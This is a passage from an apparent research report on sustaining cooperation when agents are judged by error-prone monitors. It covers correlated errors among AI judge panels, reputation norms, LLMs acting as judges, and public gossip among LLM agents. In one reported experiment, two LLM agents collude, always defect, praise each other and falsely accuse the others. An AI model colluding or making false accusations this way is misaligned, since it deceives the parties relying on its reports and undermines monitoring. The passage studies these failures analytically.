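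Slow learning also helped. With 5% noise, agents that updated their picture of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated in 82% of rounds, while agents that updated it every 5 rounds cooperated in 16%. The running example's dealings last 20 rounds on average, so most would end before the slow learners made their first update. In dealings that short, an agent depends almost entirely on its initial expectations.

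### When the monitor repeats its mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume independent errors and, in most cases, a known error rate. Rubinstein's rule starts from the accident rate, and Mahadew and Shock give their agent the true value of ε. Radner says his analysis could fail if a random event at the start kept affecting payoffs throughout the game. A monitor that misreads the same legitimate behaviour every time, as real monitors may well do, violates both assumptions, because its errors are correlated and its error rate for an unusual agent is far from the average.

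Even a moderate mistake about the false-accusation rate matters. If the monitor falsely accuses a particular agent 10% of the time instead of 5%, that agent's chance of at least four false accusations in 20 rounds rises from 1.6% to 13%.

Correlation between errors can do more damage without changing the average error rate. In each row of the next table, the monitor falsely accuses honest agents in 5% of rounds overall. In the second row, an agent's work comes in jobs that last four rounds, and the monitor misreads either all of a job or none of it. The third row is the earlier example, in which the monitor falsely accuses only one honest agent in ten, but does so in half of that agent's rounds.

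| Pattern of errors | Honest agents accused at least once in 20 rounds | Accused at least four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 64% | 1.6% |
| Same verdict for a whole four-round job | 23% | 23% |
| Concentrated on one agent in ten | 10% | 10% |

When errors are independent, punishing agents only after a fourth accusation spares nearly all the honest agents who would have been punished after one. In the other two rows, it spares almost none of them. A longer window doesn't fix the problem when errors are concentrated. The rule of 11 accusations in 100 rounds would then punish 10% of honest agents, compared with 1.1% when errors are independent.

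Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent defects in half of its rounds, the monitor accuses it in 47.5% of all rounds, slightly below the 50% for the unusual honest agent. A threshold high enough to avoid convicting the honest agent will therefore usually miss this defector too.

B would also be far too confident if it treated four accusations from one repeated misreading as independent. It would multiply the odds of guilt by 18 four times, or by about 105,000 in total, when the correct factor would be only about 18.

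Asking several monitors about the same round runs into similar trouble. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

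n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation. For this panel it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

Choosing a more varied panel may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors. Judges can also share mistakes made with high confidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges graded 84 items that a cheaper kind of grading model had confidently graded wrong. They gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated.

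These studies measured different judges on the same item. If one monitor's errors about the same agent were as correlated from round to round as those judges' errors were, 20 rounds would contain only as much evidence as 2.4 independent ones. Because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, even thousands of rounds would contain less evidence than 2.6 independent ones. In the example where the errors fall on one agent in ten, the correlation between rounds is 0.47, so the limit is about 2.1. B would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as whether A's weather file is on B's own disk.

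## How do false accusations spread when agents rely on reputation?

A false accusation spreads when agents judge one another by how they treat the accused. If A wrongly thinks B is bad, A refuses to cooperate with B, and agents that think well of B then mark A as bad. The damage depends on the norm agents use to judge and on whether they share their verdicts. With the running example's monitor, agents that share verdicts cooperate about 95% of the time under two well-known norms, simple standing and stern judging. If each agent keeps its verdicts private, cooperation falls to about 85% under simple standing and 50% under stern judging.

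### Four norms and the leading eight

In models of indirect reciprocity, a donor decides whether to give to a recipient while other agents watch and update the donor's reputation. Under all four norms in the table, giving to a good recipient earns the donor a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. The norms differ only when the recipient is bad.

| Norm | Donor gives to a bad recipient | Donor withholds from a bad recipient |
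| --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector gets a bad name for it. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact stability conditions for shared verdicts by calculating what a good name is worth. In their model, an agent can expect to be a recipient once before its next turn as a donor, so in the running example a good name is worth one gift, or 3. Giving raises the chance of a good verdict by 85 percentage points, which is worth 2.55, more than the 1 the donor gives up. Under image scoring, that calculation is the same for good and bad recipients, so a selfish agent gives to both and nobody punishes defectors. Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent can withhold from a bad recipient without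 harming its own name.

In two papers from 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all norms that take into account the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own earlier reputation. They found eight, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation near 100% when errors are rare and verdicts are public. All eight judge acts towards good recipients the same way and let a good agent withhold help from a bad one without penalty. The three remaining cases can each be judged either way, which gives the eight combinations.

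| Norm | Good donor gives to a bad recipient | Bad donor gives to a bad recipient | Bad donor withholds from a bad recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 (standing) | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad |
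| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad |

### One wrong verdict among four agents

Suppose A, B, C and D all think well of one another until A's monitor misreads a gift from B. A now thinks B is bad, while C and D still think B is good. From then on, everyone sees every act correctly, and each agent thinks well of itself.

| Donor and recipient | Stern judging | Simple standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C meets B | C gives. A marks C as bad for helping a bad agent. | C gives. Everyone marks C as good. |
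| D meets C | D gives. A marks D as bad for the same reason. | D gives. Everyone marks D as good. |
| A meets D | A withholds. B, C and D mark A as bad. | A gives. Everyone marks A as good. |
| B meets A | B withholds. C and D approve, but A marks B as bad again. | B gives. A marks B as good. |

Under simple standing, the mistake disappears and no one misses a gift because of it. Under stern judging, A ends up thinking badly of all three others, including D, which never dealt with B. All three also think badly of A, so six of the twelve opinions in the group are bad. Without another mistake, the split is permanent, because A keeps judging B, C and D badly for helping one another, and they keep judging A badly for refusing to help them.

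Under simple standing, an error does not always do so little damage. If A had been the donor to B at the start, A would have withheld, and the other three would have marked A as bad. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) uses a case like this to show how one error leads to several. A could still restore its reputation by giving to any of the others.

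Stern judging multiplies disagreement. If two observers disagree about a recipient, one will approve of whatever the donor does and the other will not, so they will disagree about the donor too. Under simple standing, both observers approve of a gift, so they disagree about the donor only if it refuses to give.

A disagreement about an agent can also end when that agent next acts towards someone the observers agree about. Under stern judging, this is as likely as a disagreement spreading to a new agent, because every agent is as likely to be the donor as the recipient. Existing disagreements therefore don't become fewer on average, and new errors add to them until the observers disagree about half of the population. At that point, an error is as likely to end a disagreement as to start one.

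### What private judgement does to cooperation

*Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) models a very large population in which a fraction q of the agents sees each act and each observer misjudges it with probability μ. If everyone sees everything and nobody misjudges, nearly all agents are good. The paper proves that if q is even slightly below 1 or μ slightly above 0, the long-run chance that one agent thinks well of another is exactly 1/2.

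The error rate affects only how quickly agreement breaks down. Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 agents that saw 99% of acts and misjudged 1% of them. The agents still largely agreed after 50 acts, but after 5,000 acts, or about 50 per agent, their opinions had no visible pattern. At an error rate of 5%, two observers who began in full agreement would agree about fewer than 60% of the other agents after ten acts per agent.

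The next table applies the four norms to the running example. Each agent has one chance to give and one to receive per round. In the private case, only one other agent sees each act, so the agents' opinions are independent. All figures are long-run averages.

| Norm | Cooperation, shared verdicts | Cooperation, private verdicts | Earnings from following the norm (private) | Earnings from constant defection (private) |
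| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple standing | 95% | 85% | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Stern judging | 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Image scoring | 67% | 67% | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| Shunning | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Image scoring gives the same 67% as tit-for-tat because it is the same rule applied to third parties. Under shunning, anyone who deals with a bad agent is judged bad too, and eventually nobody is left to give to. Stern judging has the worst incentives because a defector has a good name half of the time, just like everyone else, and keeps what it would have given.

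Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight norms and found that most fail when agents judge privately. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), includes the study and gives the details. The simulated population had 50 agents. Giving lowered the giver's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Agents missed 10% of acts and misread 5% of those they saw. Each agent either followed the norm being tested, always gave, or always withheld, and tended to copy others with higher payoffs.

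Constant defectors dominated under L3 to L6, which include simple standing and stern judging. Under L8, followers of the norm coexisted with defectors, but nobody cooperated. L1 and L7 had moderate numbers of followers, and only L2 became the population's usual strategy. Even under L1, L2 and L7, cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reached a more hopeful result for simple standing. They studied the 16 possible norms that use only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, in a model where everyone sees every act but judges it independently. For each norm, they tested whether a few newcomers using any of the other 15 could spread. Stern judging was never stable, but no other norm could spread against simple standing when a gift was worth three times what the donor gave up and observers misjudged 10% of acts. With lower error rates, simple standing was stable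 over a wider range of benefits to the recipient and losses to the donor.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki began with a population that already followed simple standing and added a few rivals. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, the norm also had to win against a population of defectors. This is difficult because, under simple standing, a defector can earn a good reputation by withholding help from another defector. Agents that start out with simple standing may therefore be able to keep it, even if the norm would be unlikely to spread among defectors. In the thesis, however, simple standing among 50 agents withstood both constant cooperators and constant defectors only in a small range of conditions.

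### Generous judgement

Forgiving 30% of reported defections raises cooperation between two tit-for-tat players from 67% to 91%. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested whether two kinds of generosity also help the leading eight. An agent with assessment generosity sometimes marks another as good when the norm calls for a bad mark. An agent with action generosity leaves the bad mark in place but sometimes gives to that agent anyway.

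The table shows their results for a population of 90, made up equally of L1 followers, constant cooperators and constant defectors.

| Misread acts | Bad marks that observers pardon | L1 followers that other followers think bad | Defectors that followers think good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0% | 0% |
| None | 5% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 5% | None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 12.5% | 13.9% |

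Generous assessment nearly doubled the share of defectors with a good reputation, but it also gave honest agents worse reputations because each observer decides alone whom to pardon. If A pardons a defector and C does not, C refuses to help the defector, and A then marks C as bad for refusing to help an agent A considers good. A private pardon therefore has the same effect as a private mistake. Schmid and colleagues found this pattern under all of the leading eight norms.

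Action generosity avoids the problem because it doesn't change how agents form opinions, but it had little effect here. When acts were misread, it reduced the share of followers whom others considered bad from 11.6% to 10.9%. It helped cooperation evolve in only a few cases and never produced full cooperation.

Allowing for errors more carefully does not solve the problem either. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) models observers that know the error rates and the share of good agents in the population. They calculate the probability that a donor is good and mark it as good with that probability. This reduced cooperation under every norm tested except image scoring. Overestimating the share of good agents generally reduced cooperation further, while slightly underestimating it sometimes helped.

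### Graded reputations and repeated offences

Agents can also give each other a score instead of a single good or bad mark, so that one bad observation does not ruin a good reputation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) added scores to the leading eight norms. In one version, scores run from −5 to 5, each good verdict adds a point, each bad verdict subtracts one, and an agent counts as good if its score is at least 0. With scores of this kind, four of the eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. Populations also recovered from a single disagreement faster and more reliably than with good and bad marks alone.

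If errors were independent, the improvement in the running example would be very large. Among partners in good standing, an honest agent's score would be below 0 in about one round in 47 million, and a constant defector's score would be 0 or higher in about one round in 59,000.

Occasional cheats would benefit too. An agent that defects in a third of its rounds gets a good verdict two thirds of the time, so its score usually stays near the top. It would have a good reputation in 98.5% of rounds and earn about 2.29 per round, compared with 2.00 for an honest agent. An agent with a perfect score could also defect for about seven rounds in a row before losing its good reputation, which is about a third of the average 20-round interaction. When Schmid and colleagues measured how accurate the scores were, the norm's followers faced only constant cooperators and constant defectors, neither of which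 exploits this tolerance in the same way.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that when reputations respond less to behaviour, gifts have to be worth more relative to their cost for cooperation to be stable.

Scores also do little to protect an honest agent that the monitor keeps misreading. If the monitor mistakes half of the agent's gifts for defections, the agent's score drifts up and down at random and is below 0 about 45% of the time.

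### Sharing opinions

Agents that compare opinions disagree less. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, showed that the level of agreement largely determines whether cooperation can be stable. They measured agreement as the chance that agent C thinks well of agent B, given that agent A does. This equals the chance that C thinks well of a randomly chosen agent when opinions are independent, and it is 1 when all verdicts are public.

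It can be proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are independent. Suppose A is deciding whether to give to B while C watches. A's future depends on what C thinks of B, but A's own opinion of B contains no information about C's opinion. A therefore gains nothing by treating good and bad recipients differently, and does best to give either to everyone or to no one.

In the running example, under simple standing with private verdicts, an agent that follows the norm earns 1.70 per round, while an agent that gives to everyone earns 1.87. As more agents stop punishing, defection becomes profitable. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found simple standing stable because all their agents watched the same acts, so their opinions partly agreed.

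The only exception is a generous form of image scoring that gives cooperating and defecting the same payoff. In the running example, agents would have to overlook about 61% of reported defections. Honest agents would then cooperate about 97% of the time, but defectors would do just as well, so nothing would stop them from slowly becoming more common.

Gossip can bring agents' opinions into agreement. In one of the models that Murase and Hilbe analyse, one agent at a time copies another's opinion of a third. Opinions are independent without gossip, but everyone agrees once there is enough of it. The copied opinion is no more likely to be correct than the one it replaces, so gossip of this kind makes opinions more alike without making them more accurate. It still protects agents that punish, because everyone else shares their opinion of the agent they are punishing. But when gossip spreads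 a false accusation, the accused agent can no longer count on anyone to think well of it.

### How language models judge donors

If language models act as monitors, their verdicts determine which norm is in force. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) wrote 43,200 short cases in which one person helps or refuses to help another. They told 21 models whether the second person was good or bad and asked them to judge the first. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

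Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad people but varied in how they judged refusing them, which puts these models between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule. Nearly all the models' verdicts also changed somewhat with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and more with the setting of the story.

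Pires and colleagues then simulated these norms in a population of 100 agents, with gifts worth five times what the giver gave up and error rates of 1%. With public reputations, average cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts therefore produced more cooperation than any other model's.

With private reputations, the same model's verdicts produced almost no cooperation. Uchida and Sasaki's result of 1/2 holds for a population that keeps following stern judging, but these simulated agents could change strategy. Once defectors had as good a reputation as anyone else, other agents copied them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, which were close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation, but that cooperation fell much less when reputations became private.

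The choice of model therefore depends on whether agents will share its verdicts. Mixing models is also a problem because their verdicts can conflict even when none of them misreads anything. Suppose a stern judge and an image scorer both watch C deal with a bad agent. The stern judge marks C as bad if C gives, and the image scorer marks C as bad if C withholds.

When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model they tested this way shifted its norm towards image scoring. That shift makes sense when reputations are private, but with public reputations it would reduce cooperation in their simulation for any model that began near simple standing or stern judging.

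### Gossip among language-model agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip among language-model agents, each instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff. The agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. After each round, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

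| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, but the lowest three results are uncertain because Zhu and colleagues ran each condition only five times and the runs varied widely. When they replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents knew in advance which number meant approval. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages. A written message can explain why an agent withheld cooperation, and observers need that reason to tell justified punishment from defection.

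Cooperation mostly survived even though the agents sometimes praised defectors or criticised cooperators. It also survived two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents earned more on average than the colluders, because they checked messages against their own experience and discounted invented criticism. This is stronger evidence that gossip limits colluders than that it protects the falsely accused, because an average can hide a few honest agents that lost most of their gifts.

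Zhu and colleagues also proved that public gossip can sustain cooperation when δ is at least c/b, a condition that the running example easily meets. One strategy in their proof gives only to agents that nobody has ever reported for defecting. If all reports are truthful, this strategy never excludes honest agents. But if the reports came from a monitor with a 5% false accusation rate, half of all honest agents would be permanently excluded after about 14 acts.

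### Punishing a bad partner without losing one's own good name

Under private judgement, an agent that refuses to help a defector risks its own reputation, because some observers may think well of that defector. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models whether an artificial agent could reduce this problem. The population has 100 adaptive agents, which stand in for people and copy successful strategies, and one artificial agent with a fixed strategy. The artificial agent could equally represent many copies of a program that share one set of records.

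Each gift was worth three times as much to the recipient as the giver gave up. Before Pires and Santos added an artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning. It was higher under image scoring but still below 65%. The agent they added gave only to those it considered good. They assumed people judged it by image scoring, because experiments suggest that people judge machines mainly by their actions and other people more by their intentions.

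Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation rose even when the artificial agent took part in only a small share of interactions. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation changed little until that share was larger, then jumped to nearly 100%. The benefit came from treating cooperators and defectors differently. An artificial agent that gave to everyone did not have this effect, and it reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing.

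More cooperation did not always bring more agreement about reputations. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where the agents had previously agreed that nearly everyone was bad. Under stern judging, disagreement fell only if people judged the artificial agent by a simpler norm. If they applied stern judging to it too, disagreement stayed at its maximum, though cooperation could still rise.

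Once the artificial agent interacted with people often enough, most of the population gave to everyone and left punishment to the agent. People then no longer risk their own reputations by punishing others, but cooperation depends on the agent's judgments. Pires and Santos assumed that the agent misremembered a reputation only 1% of the time, compared with the 5% false accusation rate in the running example.

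## What does it cost to punish on the word of one shared monitor?

In the running example, two agents who share a monitor and both suffer after every bad verdict can average at most 1.94 per round instead of 2. If the false accusation rate rises to 30% while the monitor still catches 90% of defections, that maximum falls to 1.50. The pair loses less if only the accused agent is punished, and loses nothing if the accused pays its partner a fine. In laboratory experiments, people often lose more than they need to because they keep punishing when the evidence is poor.

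### Punishing agents that everyone knows are innocent

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm could earn more by producing more than its share. No firm can see what the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

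A firm tempted to overproduce weighs the extra profit against a higher risk of a price war. If the agreement makes that risk large enough, no firm overproduces. Any low price is then caused by weak demand, and every firm can work this out. The firms must still fight the price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse. Agents that rely on a shared monitor face the same problem. If the threat of punishment deters every agent, all the remaining accusations are false, but the threat only works if the agents carry it out.

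Each firm joins the price war because the others do, and a firm that stayed out alone would only lose money. This depends on everyone seeing the same price. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) explains why this fails when verdicts are private. If A is sure that B cooperated, A knows that a bad verdict on B is a mistake. B does not know that A received the verdict, so punishing B would probably start a feud, and A does better to ignore it.

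In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one, although none of them ever cheats. These figures are close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars hold the cartel together, although economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing. Similarly, regular sanctions in a marketplace do not show that its agents are misbehaving.

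### The price of joint punishment

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce calculated the minimum loss from punishing agents on the word of one shared monitor. Suppose the monitor issues one verdict per round on a pair of agents. It reports a defection with probability α if both give, and with probability 1 − β if one withholds. Each report of a defection lowers each agent's future payoffs by L.

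An agent that withholds saves c and raises the chance of a bad verdict by 1 − α − β. The punishment deters it if (1 − α − β)L is at least c, so the smallest L that works is c / (1 − α − β), or 1.18 in the running example. Honest agents still receive a bad verdict with probability α in each round they cooperate, so the best average payoff is

b − c − cα / (1 − α − β).

The average is 2 − 0.06 = 1.94. With a false accusation rate of 30%, L has to be 1.67, and the average falls to 2 − 0.50 = 1.50.

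The discount factor does not appear in the formula. More patient agents lose more when cooperation ends, so they can end it less often. A bad verdict needs only a 3.2% chance of ending cooperation permanently when δ is 0.95, and 0.6% when δ is 0.99, and the average payoff is 1.94 in both cases. Patience matters only because the future has to be worth at least L, which requires a δ of about 0.38 in the running example and 0.53 when α is 30%.

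Under a milder rule with the same average payoff, both agents withhold for one round after 64% of bad verdicts, chosen by a shared random draw. They can forgive the other 36%, but if they forgave any more, an agent would gain by defecting.

A pardon based on new evidence about a particular round, such as A's weather file being on B's disk, corrects a mistake and leaves the threat against real defection in place. But the evidence has to be hard to fake, because joint punishment also hurts B, which gives B a reason to vouch for A even when A did defect.

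Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also showed that agents can do better if they receive verdicts less often. Suppose the monitor reports its verdicts every two rounds, and the agents punish only if both were bad. Two false accusations in a row are rare, and an agent that defects in the first round does not know whether the second verdict will be good, which would spare it punishment. In the running example, the best average payoff rises to 1.97, although each punishment has to be about 20 times as severe.

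All these figures assume that the agents know the error rates and that errors are independent from round to round. If one agent in the pair is unusual and the monitor issues a bad verdict in half of the pair's honest rounds, the formula gives only 0.75. The partner's payoff falls just as far, although its own behaviour doesn't cause the monitor's errors.

### Punishing only the accused

Even if the firms in Green and Porter's model suspected one firm of defecting, they could not punish it alone, because a price war hurts every firm. A monitor that issues a separate verdict on each agent allows punishment to be targeted more precisely. The table shows the average payoff under each rule when punishment is just enough to deter defection and the monitor catches 90% of defections.

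| Rule | α = 5% | α = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict on the pair, both punished | 1.94 | 1.50 |
| Separate verdicts, both punished if either is accused | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Separate verdicts, partner withholds a gift from the accused | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| Separate verdicts, accused pays its partner a fine | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Punishing both agents when either is accused is the worst rule because the monitor has two chances per round to make a false accusation. If the agents punished only when the monitor accused both of them in the same round, the averages would return to 1.94 and 1.50. But honest agents are both accused only once in 400 rounds in the running example, so each agent would have to lose 23.5 from the punishment.

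Withholding a gift from A wastes less than punishing both agents, because B keeps what it would have given. In the running example, B needs to withhold a gift after only 41% of accusations. Contrite tit-for-tat, which withholds one after nearly every accusation, averages 1.91 and so punishes more than it has to.

Under a 1994 theorem by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, sufficiently patient agents can come as close as they like to the full payoff of 2, even when public verdicts are noisy, if the verdicts distinguish one agent's defection from another's. The ceiling of 1.94 therefore comes from punishing both agents together, not from false accusations alone.

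The fine, like the apology fee calculated earlier, has to be at least 1.18 and takes nothing from the pair as a whole. This works only if the monitor identifies which agent defected. If it reports only that someone in the pair defected, a payment from A to B would deter A but reward B for defecting. Both would have to pay an outsider instead, and each would lose the same 0.06 per round as under joint punishment.

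### Ten partners, one monitor

Suppose A exchanges gifts with ten partners in every round, and a partner that sees an accusation withholds its next gift. A is honest, but each monitor falsely accuses it 5% of the time. The partners can run ten separate monitors with independent errors or share one that judges A once per round.

| | Ten separate monitors | One shared monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gifts lost per round | 0.5 | 0.5 |
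| Chance of losing at least one gift | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of losing three or more | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

A's average loss is the same whether its partners use separate monitors or share one. With separate monitors, A often loses one gift and almost never loses many. With a shared monitor, A usually loses nothing, but over 20 rounds it has a 64% chance of losing every gift in at least one round. In a normal round, A receives 30 and gives away 10. After a shared error, it receives nothing and still has to give away 10 to keep its good reputation. If it doesn't have 10 in reserve, it will fail to give to some partners, so the monitor's next accusation will be correct.

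Separate monitors are safer only if their errors are independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, like those of the nine AI judges described earlier, the spread in A's losses would be about halfway between the two columns.

Sharing verdicts carelessly can also make things worse. Suppose the partners keep their ten monitors but all punish A whenever any one monitor accuses it. A then loses all ten gifts in 40% of rounds, an average of four gifts per round instead of half a gift. A shared monitor avoids this and also prevents the disagreements that spread through a group when agents keep private reputations.

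### What people do with unreliable evidence

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested shared verdicts on 339 people in groups of three. In each of 50 rounds, every player either kept or contributed all of their 20 tokens. Each contribution gave every group member 10 points, so a player earned 20 points per round if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did. In half of the treatments, the public record showed 10% of contributions as refusals. It never showed a refusal as a contribution, so in this report's terms α was 10% and β was zero.

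Some groups could punish. For each point a player spent, the target lost 3 points under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Net earnings, accurate record | Net earnings, noisy record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

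Earnings rose with the severity of punishment when records were accurate, but groups with regular punishment earned the least when records were noisy. Their extra contributions were worth about 2.8 points per player per round, while punishment destroyed about 5.7. Under strong punishment, the extra contributions were worth 6.0 points and punishment destroyed 4.5.

With noisy records, the difference between regular and strong punishment is statistically fairly solid. The difference between regular punishment and none is less certain, because it was significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment and no punishment did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that either strength of punishment made groups better off when 10% of contributions looked like refusals.

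Part of the damage came about because contributors who received more punishment were less likely to contribute in the next round. This reaction was weaker, though still present, when the public record had wrongly shown them as refusing to contribute, perhaps because they understood why the others had punished them.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied how reliable the evidence was. In the experiment, 192 people played ten rounds in groups of four. Each player could contribute up to 20 units per round, and each unit contributed gave every member of the group 0.4 units. Players then saw a figure for each of the others' contributions. Depending on the condition, the figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and otherwise random. Each observer received an independent figure, so the experiment tested private verdicts.

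Grechenig and colleagues expected people to punish less when they were less sure. The opposite happened.

| Accuracy of the evidence | Opportunities in which players punished | Average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 12.8% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 16.4 |
| 50% | 25.2% | 11.3 |

As the evidence got worse, individual punishments became slightly milder but much more frequent, so total punishment rose by about two thirds from the top row to the bottom row. Only the difference between those two rows was statistically significant. Average earnings fell from 36.7 units per round with accurate evidence to 31.2 with evidence that was right half the time. In groups with the same poor evidence and no way to punish, players contributed 8.8 units on average, which implies earnings of about 35.3. These groups earned more than the groups that could punish, even though punishing was optional.

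People seem to handle noise better when their only punishment is to stop cooperating. Aoyagi and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. In one treatment, players saw each other's moves. In the other two, they saw signals that misreported each move 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in one of these treatments, while in the other each player privately saw only the signal about the other's move. Cooperation rates were similar in all three treatments, although in theory private signals should make cooperation much harder.

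Players achieved this by changing their strategies. The most common cooperative strategies punished a first defection when moves were visible but waited for more evidence when signals were noisy. After punishing, players returned to cooperation more slowly with private signals than with public ones. The published version, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), concludes that these changes reduced the efficiency lost to noise.

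These experiments differ in several ways, so they cannot show exactly why people were lenient in one and punitive in the others. One likely reason is that withholding cooperation from an innocent partner in a two-player game risks a valuable relationship. In the group experiments, players had no fixed labels from round to round, so a punished player could not easily tell whom to retaliate against.

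The effects of punishment also depend on who decides it. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) let groups punish a member only by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals punished on their own, whether records were accurate or noisy, mainly because fewer contributors were punished. By contrast, in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, Fischer et al. (2016) found that giving one player all the power to punish ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

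### Which errors can harsher punishment offset?

Agents can try to make up for a weak monitor by punishing more severely. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) examines when this works in a large population with shared reputations. An agent in the model can give, withhold, or accept a loss to make the recipient worse off. The paper compares five ways information can fail.

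| What goes wrong | Benefit needed relative to cost | Does costly punishment help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody observes an act, and the old reputation stands | Unchanged | Not needed |
| An agent's reputation is unavailable | Higher | Yes |
| The monitor reads a defection as cooperation | Higher | Yes |
| The monitor assigns a reputation at random | Higher | No |
| An intended gift fails | Higher | No |

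The first row is surprising. If the monitor sees only a quarter of an agent's acts, each verdict lasts four times as long, so a good reputation is worth four times as much. This exactly offsets the lower chance of being seen, as long as agents stay in the group long enough for the monitor to judge them several times.

When reputations are sometimes unavailable, agents should treat a stranger as good. In the running example, cooperation is then stable if agents can look up a reputation more than a third of the time. If they can also give up 0.5 to make a bad agent lose 4, the relative amounts Kim and Murase use in one illustration, they need to look up reputations only a seventh of the time. Honest agents lose almost nothing from this harsher punishment, because they nearly always have good reputations and so rarely face it.

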